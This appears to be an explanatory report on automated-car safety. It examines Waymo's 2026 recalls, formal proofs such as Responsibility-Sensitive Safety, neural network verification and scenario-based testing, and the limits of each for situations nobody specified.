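In the first of three rounds of freeway cases, one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars recognise closures.

The second round followed on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with construction under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the second explanation is right, a car may have detected the cones but driven between them to avoid a hazard in the traffic that it rated as worse. One passenger, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), remembered that "the lanes were kind of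 all merging" as the car approached.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again and recalled 3,871 of them. The June update improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. This last change is the most interesting for unfamiliar situations, because the car can act without being certain. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

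Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, after 14 weeks with no event of the kind that Waymo later listed. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that three more cars drove into a coned-off construction area on 9 November. That made 11 incidents. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury.

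California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Rivers reports. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country. Its recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The June update did not necessarily fail. A sign at a ramp, a gap between cones during a merge and a closed lane in October are different inputs, and the software could have improved at one while remaining poor at another. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not, so some of the cars in the autumn incidents may have run software that never received the June remedy. These distinctions matter very little to a road worker behind the cones, who needs cars to stay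 out of closed lanes in general. Waymo twice returned its cars to freeways before they could do that.

California also cited an incident during a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, in which highway police weave across the lanes with their lights on to slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officer blocked it.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls meeting the same manoeuvre as a newcomer to California. Hogan had no idea what it was, but saw a police car swerving about with its lights on and stayed behind it. One driver's memory is weak evidence about drivers in general, but it illustrates well what people hope an automated car will do, which is to work out from somebody's odd behaviour what that person wants. Of the incidents in these files, this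 one is most like the standing example, because the road ahead looked passable and the reason not to take it was what another person intended.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, covering its cars' behaviour at intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. In a defect similar to the school-bus one, a car could stop for an officer's signal and then fail to stay stopped.

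The recall follows a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. It is too early to tell whether the update will solve the problem.

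A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry assumes that the officer is still there and that the last instruction still applies. The Waymo's behaviour suggests that its software dropped the instruction, or gave it too little weight, once the officer was out of view. A collision in Austin in May 2026 was broadly similar, although nothing published connects it with the recall. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, then entered and collided with a passenger car. No injuries were reported.

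In the standing example, too, the stopped car half hides the gunman. A system that drops its estimate of a threat as soon as the person ducks behind the bonnet would be least cautious when the danger was greatest. Engineers can test for this without staging a gunman, by hiding an officer, a cyclist or a child for two seconds in simulation and checking whether the car still behaves as if that person were there.

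### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

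Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so by these figures the Waymo hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy that the modelled driver would have.

The comparison fairly addresses who brakes better once a child appears. But "in the same situation" presumably includes the same approach speed, and NHTSA is asking whether the car showed appropriate caution before that moment. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the distance in which a car slows from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. On Waymo's figures, a car going just over 1 mph slower and braking equally hard would therefore have stopped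 before it reached the child. A driver who had noticed the school, the guard and the double-parked cars might well have been going slower than that.

Waymo has since described a broader benchmark, a model it presented in June 2026. According to Auto Connected Car News (2026), the model simulates how a competent driver updates beliefs about the traffic, and it can assess both whether a driver avoids a conflict early and how the driver reacts to one. A comparison with this model would be closer to NHTSA's question.

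This collision resembles the standing example in that a stopped vehicle hides a person and the car has a few seconds or less to react. But driving instructors warn about children running out between parked cars, and engineers have tested for it for years. They can set the child's speed and starting point, run the scene thousands of times, and score each run by whether the car hits the child and at what speed. The disagreement in Santa Monica is over the right approach speed near a school.

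In the gunman case, a collision is easy to avoid, so impact speed is not a useful measure. Comparing the car with a modelled human driver would not help either until someone had decided what a competent driver does on seeing a rifle.

### Do the fixes hold?

Waymo's updates reach the whole fleet quickly. The school-bus correction took 12 days to install and the June freeway update took 13. Human drivers have no equivalent way of learning from each other's mistakes. Waymo can also turn the recording of each incident into a permanent test. Hogan expects robotaxis to mature through successive recalls, as Waymo solves each problem they meet.

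The files only partly support this view. They contain no clear proof that a fix failed to correct the particular mechanism Waymo identified in each case. But the kind of behaviour the public cares about, such as passing a school bus or driving into roadworks, returned within weeks or months. In the January school-bus case, it happened in a way that the software correction could not have prevented. A fix is therefore good evidence about the incident that prompted it, but much weaker evidence about the next one of the same type.

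Most of these situations were familiar. School buses, floods, cones and police officers all appear in drivers' handbooks, and in nearly every case nobody disputed what the car ought to do. The difficulty was recognising the situation or deciding which of two sound rules took priority. If developers need several attempts to handle cases this familiar, they have little reason to expect their first attempt to work in a case nobody has described.

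The number of incidents is a poor measure of the number of distinct faults. The 13 freeway events behind the June recall happened on only three days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same road layout, so the 13 events may represent only two or three faults. This also makes a software fault more dangerous than one person's lapse, because one car after another can drive through the same cones.

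The incidents are also a selected sample. NHTSA learned what happened in Atlanta from the press. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, which must help explain why the district could document so many cases. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, but a near miss on a quiet street may be recorded only in the company's own logs. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate a failure rate. Comparisons with people need the same care, since none of the five human drivers who passed the bus in Austin that January morning prompted a federal investigation.

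Successes are even less visible. If a Waymo has ever recognised an unfamiliar danger and driven away from it, no law required the company to report it. A failure might also go unreported. In the running example, a car that stopped smoothly behind the obstacle would not get a citation. Unless the gunman then did something that made the news, there would be no public record of the incident, and the company's own data would show an ordinary stop behind a stationary car.

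## Can a mathematical proof cover the unspecified case?

A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a defined set, including those missing from road records because no car has encountered them, so it seems well suited to situations nobody specified. Machine-checked proofs already exist for some ordinary software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4. Driving is harder because the proof has to cover streets and people as well as code.

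### What goes into a proof

A proof needs a model of the car, a model of its surroundings and a property to prove. It shows only that the property holds if the car and its surroundings behave as modelled. The running example poses problems for both models and for the property.

The model of the system has to include the neural networks that interpret the camera images. A single camera can supply millions of input values. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia found that existing methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. Five years later, Guan and colleagues still describe formal verification of end-to-end driving policies as much less developed than benchmark testing.

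The model of the environment has to include what other people can do. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, includes a typical model and a shield, a program that overrides the driving software to prevent collisions with pedestrians. Each pedestrian in the model has only a position, which can change by up to 1 m in any direction every half second. The shield works even in the worst case the model allows, when a pedestrian walks into the car's path at 2 m/s. A person with a rifle is identical in this model to a person with a shopping bag, so no theorem about the model can distinguish between them.

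The property is usually that the car doesn't collide with anything. In the standing example, a smooth stop behind the obstacle satisfies it.

Faster computers and better proof software may eventually make it possible to verify larger networks, but someone will still have to define what the people in the model can do and what counts as harm.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to prove something about driving as a whole is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) first rule out zero accidents as a goal, because a car with traffic on every side can't stop the others from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and is careful enough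 to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They present this as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people.

RSS formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rule about the car in front gives a minimum following distance:

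*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *ρa*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. During its response time *ρ*, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of at most *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *c*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

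In the standing example, *v* is 13.4 m/s and *w* is 0, because the car ahead has stopped. Suppose that *ρ* is 0.5 s, *a* is 2 m/s² and *b* is 4 m/s². Then

*d* = 6.7 + 0.25 + 14.4²/8 ≈ 33 m.

At 40 m, the car complies with the rule. If it responds at once, it stops at least 7 m short of the obstacle, beside the armed person. It may also wait another half second, until the gap is 33 m, and stop closer to the obstacle. Both stops are safe under RSS.

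The proof that a compliant car never hits the one in front works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car makes what RSS calls the proper response, which is to stay within the acceleration limit during the response time and then brake at a rate of at least *b*. The formula leaves enough room for the car to finish this response without a collision, either at a safe distance or stopped. The same reasoning applies to every later unsafe moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and conclude that no collisions can occur if everybody on the road follows the rules.

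Other researchers have made the proofs more rigorous. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), Roohi, Kaur and colleagues pointed out that the original proofs were done by hand and that some were only sketches. While restating the rules precisely, they found that one rule, read literally, would prevent a car that had stopped after a close call from ever moving forward again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a machine-checked proof, but only for motion along the lane.

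A proof can be mathematically correct and still rely on wrong values. If the front car brakes harder than *c*, the proof no longer applies. Setting *c* extremely high would remove that risk, but the car would then have to treat all moving traffic as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies variable road conditions as a serious obstacle to applying RSS to real cars, because allowing for the worst road makes the car overcautious on all the others. On ice that limits braking to 2 m/s², the formula for the standing example gives a safe distance of 59 m instead of 33 m. A car that wrongly assumed a dry road would treat 40 m as safe and hit the obstacle.

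RSS makes an exception for lane markings. According to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page, if an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must veer into the next lane, even across a line, provided that this doesn't cause another collision. But this duty applies only when a collision threatens, and none does in the standing example. The distance rules also allow the car to swerve into an empty lane. RSS therefore accepts either stopping or swerving, and the planner must choose between them.

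### Hidden pedestrians and attackers

RSS sets separate distances for pedestrians. For someone standing in a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that the car must be able to stay outside a circle of radius 50 cm around the person. This margin is sensible if the person might step sideways, but it offers no protection if the person has a rifle.

A hidden person is more difficult to handle because the car can't respond to someone it can't see. If it assumed that something could shoot out of every hidden spot at any speed, it could never pass a parked van or pull out of a side street. Under RSS, the car must therefore assume that a hidden road user may be there, but it can rule out "unreasonable" behaviour, such as moving faster than a set limit. For example, it may assume that a child behind a parked car won't dart into its path. Once the person comes into view, the ordinary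 rules apply.

The verdict therefore depends on what somebody has decided is reasonable. In the Santa Monica collision, the Waymo's 17 mph would have been acceptable under the assumption that hidden pedestrians move slowly. If the assumption allows for running children, the car should probably have been going slower.

No choice of limit covers an attacker. Someone who rushes at the car on purpose is behaving unreasonably by definition, so RSS lets the car assume that this won't happen. The gunman in the recurring example can shoot from behind the stopped car without moving, while obeying every rule that RSS sets for pedestrians.

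An engineer could add the missing property, for instance that the car must stop at least 15 m short of a person labelled as a threat. With the values used above, the car would need 33 + 15 = 48 m, so braking from 40 m away would be too late. If it can rely on braking at 6 m/s², it needs only about 39 m and can guarantee the gap. The arithmetic is no harder to prove for keeping away from a gunman than for following a lorry. But the proof can't supply the label, because nobody has defined a threat in quantities that a car can measure.

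### Proofs about neural networks

The RSS proofs don't depend on how a car works inside. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes each vehicle as a black box under a contract. A learned driving policy can therefore have the same guarantee as any other driver if it meets the contract, but someone still has to show that it does.

One approach is to prove things about the network directly. Suppose a pixel's brightness ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. A neuron that doubles this number and subtracts 1 produces a value between −0.2 and 0.2. In most networks, a ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves a range of 0 to 0.2. A verifier calculates such ranges layer by layer until it has one for the output, such as a steering angle. If that range lies within safe limits, the network is safe for every brightness in the original range, including values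 nobody has tested.

The calculated range is often wider than the true one. If two neurons always hold the same value and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But a verifier that uses only each neuron's range, 0 to 0.2, will calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The calculated range always contains the true one, so a successful proof is sound, but a failed one doesn't show that the network is unsafe. Better methods narrow the range by tracking how each value depends on the input, or by splitting the input range into smaller pieces.

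Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the field's annual contest and still call neural network verification an open problem. One of the standard tasks uses collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and five inputs. Another uses image classifiers built on the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its organisers deliberately kept these classifiers small, at 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and the classifiers label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, while driving models built on general language models typically have billions.

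The properties the verifiers check are also modest. In many of the image tasks, they check whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can change the network's answer. For the transformers, the change is at most 1/255 of the brightness range. A proof like this about a photograph of the gunman could show that faint camera noise won't alter the planned path, but it wouldn't cover the same man standing a metre to the left.

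A more promising task in the contest replaces pixel noise with an image generator. Five numbers control the image, including the distance to a car ahead, and the verifier checks whether a second network's estimate of that distance stays close to the distance given to the generator. A proof can then cover a range of fairly realistic scenes, but only those the generator can produce. For the proof to cover scenes with gunmen, someone would have to think of gunmen before building the generator.

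### Steering between the test conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied these methods to networks that steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. They used a highway and an urban road with tighter bends. For each road they trained one network in clear weather only, and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons and controlled only the steering, while separate software held the speed at 20 mph.

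At regular points along the route, Ghalan and colleagues took one image in clear conditions and another from the same position in, say, fog. They blended the two using a number *s*, from 0 for the clear image to 1 for full fog, so that the verification involved a single unknown instead of thousands of separate pixels. For each position, they split the range of *s* into 16 pieces and calculated how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value. The network passed if the average deviation along the route could never exceed about 0.8 degrees, the steering error they estimated would take the car out of its lane.

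On the urban road, the calculation covered 133 positions, each with its own value of *s*. Testing ten strengths at each position would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

Excluding the clear-weather cases, where there was nothing to prove, the verifier's verdict matched the simulated driving in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, it rejected a network that had driven without trouble, because it found a pattern of fog or darkness, varying from one position to the next, that would push the average steering error over the limit. No single drive in the simulator could produce such a pattern, but the rejections were correct under the verifier's requirement, which is stricter than the simulated test.

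Two of the matches are less convincing. On the urban road, the network trained only in clear weather steered out of its lane on every run in fog and in low sun. Yet the calculated steering error at full strength was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. It exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths, reaching 101% in fog and 187% in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to this excess, but the failed runs used full-strength fog and sun. The steering limit evidently didn't capture whatever took the car out of its lane, possibly because the calculation didn't include the views from a car that has started to drift. Nobody has yet tested the prediction by driving in the intermediate conditions.

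The guarantee also covers blended images, but an even blend of a daytime and a night-time image is not a picture of dusk. Ghalan and colleagues had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element, and they consider describing the disturbance, rather than solving the mathematics, the main limit on such proofs. The gunman example shows how severe that limit is. If an image of the street were blended with one that includes the gunman, the proof would cover only a gunman who fades into view, always in the same place and pose.

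### A checked filter around an unchecked planner

The other approach checks what the network proposes to do, without proving anything about the network itself. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally drives while a monitor checks safety conditions. When one of these conditions is about to fail, a simpler, verified controller takes over. For driving, the monitor typically checks whether the car would collide, leave the drivable area, or become unable to carry out its fallback manoeuvre.

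RSS suits this arrangement well. The monitor computes *d* and makes the car brake unless the gap is larger. Engineers have to verify a few lines of arithmetic instead of millions of parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such filters as a practical complement to testing while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) report in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* that developers already often divide the work in a similar way, using learned methods only for higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and conventional software as a safeguard underneath.

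The monitor still has to locate everything. If it relies on the same learned perception as the planner, one perception error can make both fail. If it uses only simple methods that engineers can verify, its perception is worse. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of such monitors a major bottleneck. They derive conditions under which a monitor can use the output of learned components and still keep its formal guarantee.

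A filter can also only remove options. In the standing example, an RSS filter allows the planner either to stop smoothly or to swerve into the empty lane, whereas the strict ban on crossing solid lines discussed earlier would block the swerve. But the RSS filter does not turn a proposed stop into an escape. A shield that limits speed near pedestrians could even slow a car's escape from one. Good behaviour in the unspecified case therefore still has to come from the unproved network, and a filter can at best leave that behaviour unchanged.

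### Are the assumptions too strong?

In 2024 the risk researcher David Manheim argued that engineers could combine these pieces into a car that is provably safe in a limited sense. A verified kernel would run the software, and measured failure rates would describe the sensors. RSS would define responsible driving, and provable code would keep the neural network's driving within that definition. Manheim calls a car safe if it doesn't cause accidents. If someone removes a stop sign or deliberately rams the car, that person is at fault, and criminal law can deal with it.

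Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for debate about AI, objected that RSS proves things about a simplified model of driving. A real road may be more slippery than the car estimates, its software may misread the layout, or an obstruction may force it off the marked lanes. Habryka also thought that a car could follow RSS and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. Manheim had originally written that compliant cars would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After the exchange, Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, including pedestrians who jump out in front of the car. Manheim was right that RSS covers pedestrians, which Habryka had at first denied. But Habryka's main objection still holds, because the hard part is making sure the model matches the real road, and the proof assumes that it does.

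Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, claimed more generally that nobody can prove safety in an open world. Such a proof would require an exact measure of the car's uncertainty about things unlike anything it has met. Methods for detecting novelty depend on the network representing new things differently from familiar ones, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee this. Manheim accepted the general claim but denied that it rules out the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents. Dietterich suggested calling that goal "provable safety modulo assumptions", and Manheim adopted the name. It means safety given a stated list of assumptions, and Dietterich suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the list.

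Andrew Dickson, in a critique also from 2024, addressed proposals to control advanced AI in general through formal proof. Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, and used the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson also pointed out that a proof describes a design, so someone has to check that the actual machine matches it. For a car, that includes checking the state of the brakes and tyres. Manheim replied that Dickson had answered the boldest proposals reasonably, if uncharitably, but had wrongly attributed the same claims to more modest ones.

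Most of these positions are compatible. Dietterich's claim is about an open world and Manheim's is about a world with stated limits, so both can be true. Habryka accepts that the RSS proofs are valid within their model. Dickson expects proofs about approximate models to help make automated cars safer, but not to guarantee that they won't crash. None of the four offers a guarantee for the standing example, and Manheim intentionally defines safety to exclude attackers.

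Manheim, Habryka and Dickson disagree about how much of the danger on the road remains when a car follows every rule in the model. Manheim thinks ordinary engineering can handle most of the remaining danger, while Habryka and Dickson think most of the difficulty lies in the unproved step. Waymo's recalls give Habryka and Dickson some support, because a car could make most of the mistakes that led to the recalls without breaking the RSS rule on following distance.

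## How does scenario-based testing try to cover rare situations?

Developers look for mistakes like the ones behind Waymo's recalls mainly by testing. If they simply drive a long way and see what goes wrong, most of the miles repeat the same easy situations. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, considered testing by distance too expensive for highly automated cars. They proposed scenario-based testing, in which developers choose the situations and vary them on purpose.

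The best-known version of scenario-based testing comes from PEGASUS, a German research project with 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen. The project ran from 2016 to 2019, cost about 34.5 million euros and developed a procedure for one example product, an automated system for motorway driving at up to 130 km/h.

### Where the scenarios come from

PEGASUS drew on test drives, recordings of ordinary traffic, driving simulators, crash records, laws and technical standards. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) lists crash databases from Germany, China, South Korea and the United States that researchers have used as sources of test scenarios. Crash records are useful because they show what has hurt people, but they leave out near misses.

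Experts can add situations that the data lack. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a dissertation written in cooperation with Volkswagen, Zhu (2025) ran workshops where experts took a driving scenario, worked out which manoeuvres would be hazardous in it, and then asked what conditions around the car could cause those manoeuvres. This could well lead to the standing example, since someone who asks when stopping in the lane would be dangerous may think of an attack. Zhu also built software that reconstructs scenarios from disengagements, the moments in test drives when the automation stopped driving.

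*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) points out that neither experts nor recorded data can guarantee a complete collection of scenarios. Experts can't think through every combination, and recorded data help only if they contain traces of the relevant events.

Developers can share scenarios in databases. Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues report in *Augmenting Scenario Description Languages for Intelligence Testing of Automated Driving Systems* that the Safety Pool database holds a quarter of a million scenarios. *scenario.center* (2024) presents a public database built from real traffic data.

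### Three levels of detail

Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels at which engineers can describe a scenario. A functional scenario uses words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, so that a simulator can run it.

In a PEGASUS example, the functional scenario is a car approaching a slow traffic jam on a curved three-lane motorway in summer rain. The logical version has ten ranges, including 50 to 300 m for the car's distance and 20 to 100 micrometres for the size of the raindrops. In the concrete version, the car is 200 m away and the drops measure 30 micrometres.

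The functional version of the standing example might read: "On a two-lane street with a solid centre line, the car approaches another car that has stopped in its lane. An armed person stands half hidden behind the stopped car. The oncoming lane is empty." The other two levels could look like this.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the approaching car | 8–16 m/s | 13.4 m/s |
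| Distance to the stopped car | 20–80 m | 40 m |
| Part of the person out of sight | 0–90% | 50% |
| Angle between the weapon and the approaching car | 0–180° | 90° |
| Distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle | 30–300 m | 300 m |
| Gap to the vehicle behind | 5–100 m | 100 m |
| Light | 1–50,000 lux | 10,000 lux |
| Road grip (friction coefficient) | 0.2–0.9 | 0.8 |

The table already leaves out some of the situation's meaning, because whoever wrote it included no parameter for what the armed person intends or how bystanders are behaving. A tester could add a parameter for whether bystanders run, but would have to think of it first.

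### A hundred million tests

If the tester picks ten values for each of the eight parameters, there are 100 million combinations. At 20 seconds each, running them all on one simulator at normal speed would take about 63 years. A thousand simulators could finish in just over three weeks, which a large company could afford. But this covers only one functional scenario, and the company would have to repeat the work for each new software release. On a test track, at ten minutes per run, the same tests would take about 1,900 years.

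PEGASUS divides testing between simulation, test tracks and public roads. In simulation, software varies the parameters of all the logical scenarios and looks for critical cases. Engineers repeat selected cases on a test track, partly to check that the simulator matches reality. Drives on public roads follow guidelines on route, weather and time of day, but are not directly tied to the list of scenarios. They are partly meant to produce what the project calls "surprises", which go back into the database.

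Testers also thin out the combinations. A common method is to cover all pairs, so that every value of each parameter meets every value of each other parameter at least once. At least 100 tests are necessary, because any two parameters alone have 100 combinations, and 121 are always enough. To see why, give each parameter eleven values, numbered 0 to 10, and number the parameters themselves 0 to 7. For every choice of *a* and *b* from 0 to 10, run one test in which parameter *k* takes the value

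*a* + *k* × *b*, keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

Because 11 is prime, any value of one parameter appears with any value of another in exactly one of the 121 tests. A tester who needs only ten values for a parameter can replace the eleventh with any of the others.

Cutting 100 million tests to 121 works well for faults that depend on one or two parameters. But any three parameters have 1,000 combinations, and 121 tests can include at most 12% of them. Whether the car detects the rifle probably depends on at least the distance, the light and how much of the person is hidden. If the car fails at only one combination of these three, an all-pairs test will probably miss it.

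Another approach is to sample each value as often as it occurs in real traffic. Neurohr and colleagues note that this makes sense only if a scenario's likelihood reflects its importance for safety, and that unlikely combinations of values can be the critical ones. A third approach is to let software search for combinations that make the car fail.

### Does one pass vouch for its neighbours?

All of these shortcuts depend on an assumption about the untested cases. If the car passes at 40 m and at 50 m, testers assume it would also pass at 45 m. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that this holds for learned perception, because small changes to an image can change what a network detects in it.

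Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined the assumption that an autopilot that passes a harder test will also pass an easier one. They used eight openly available autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end. In simulation, each autopilot had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction while a vehicle with priority approached at the speed limit and another was stopped further along the route. Moving either vehicle further away makes the task easier, because any manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe. Yet five of the eight autopilots, including all four end-to-end ones, passed a harder test but failed an easier one. Where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests of that type.

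Braking was inconsistent too. Li and colleagues found that the autopilot Apollo needed 26 m more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than it needed from the point where it reached 27.5 m/s while braking from 30 m/s. Seven of the eight autopilots braked inconsistently in this way, and all eight accelerated inconsistently. The autopilot built into the CARLA simulator crossed a junction safely in one test, but crashed when another test began from a position and speed it had reached partway through the first.

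So a pass on the concrete scenario in the table is weak evidence about a car going 12 m/s with 45 m to spare. Commercial cars may well be more consistent than these open systems. A developer can check for consistency by making tests easier step by step and looking for new failures, but Li and colleagues found that common test methods rarely do this. They conclude that testing can't currently provide strong enough guarantees and want developers to design autopilots to behave consistently, though they find it hard to see how anyone could ensure this for end-to-end systems.

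### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of situations in a defined set that the tests have exercised. If a tester runs all 100 million combinations, coverage of the logical scenario is 100% for the chosen values. The lack of tests with a knife or a second attacker doesn't lower the score, because those situations were never in the set.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness. Completeness concerns whether the driving data contain all the relevant details of the operational design domain, and whether the scenarios describe all the relevant details in those data. A collection can be incomplete and still have high coverage.

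Several studies have tried to test whether a set of scenario categories is complete. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) cut drone recordings of German motorways into three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles, and a neural network sorted the scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then added a hypothetical category that nobody had seen, and calculated how many scenes a collection would need for a 95% chance of containing every category, including the unseen one.

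With 64 categories, the number of scenes required was about 29,500 if an unseen category made up one scene in 10,000, and about 297,000 if it made up one in 100,000. Both figures are close to three divided by the frequency, because the chance of missing the new category falls to about 5% after that many independent scenes. The requirement also depends on how many categories the network divides the traffic into. For an unseen category that makes up one scene in 1,000, 64 categories required about 3,900 scenes and 128 required about 30,000. The recordings had supplied about 14,000 scenes, so the same data could count as complete with 64 categories but incomplete with 128. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

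The gunman poses a more basic problem because each scene contains only the positions and speeds of vehicles. Even if an armed person had stood on the motorway during the recording, the data would at most have shown vehicles slowing down or changing lanes, so the network could not have created a category for that situation. A longer recording in the same format wouldn't help.

A catalogue written by experts can also miss situations. In *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von Grundszenarien für die Bundesautobahn*, Weber, Eckstein and colleagues aimed to describe driving on a German motorway completely. They added several new scenarios and complicating factors after discussing the concept at an international expert workshop, which suggests that another workshop might find more. Motorways are also an easy case, with no junctions and normally no pedestrians.

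*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 4,021 rare scenes from Waymo's logs of city driving. In a case study of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules picked out about 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept roughly a third of that. The collection's 11 categories include construction, cyclists, special vehicles and debris, but none is for hostile people. A scene with a gunman could still end up in the category for scenes that fit nowhere else. It could also end up in one that Waymo filled by having a general AI model search the logs for unusual objects, though someone had to tell the model which objects to look for.

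### The neat stop passes

Even if somebody thinks of the gunman and adds the scene to the database, the tester still needs a pass criterion. Menzel and colleagues point out that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behaviour.

A car usually passes a scenario test if it doesn't collide, keeps enough distance and obeys traffic rules. In the running example, a car that brakes evenly and stops 5 m behind the obstacle meets all three criteria. Its time to collision (the gap divided by the current speed) never falls below about two seconds. A car that swerves fails because it crosses the solid line. Adding the scene to the database with these criteria therefore makes matters slightly worse, because the developer now has a recorded pass for the wrong behaviour.

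Pass criteria also go wrong in ordinary traffic. Research on automatically generated driving tests often checks only whether the car stays in its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) shows a simulated car that drove through a red light but passed its test because it had stayed in its lane. Li and colleagues point out that a car can often satisfy safety criteria by not moving. Three of the eight autopilots they tested never completed a lane change, however much room they had.

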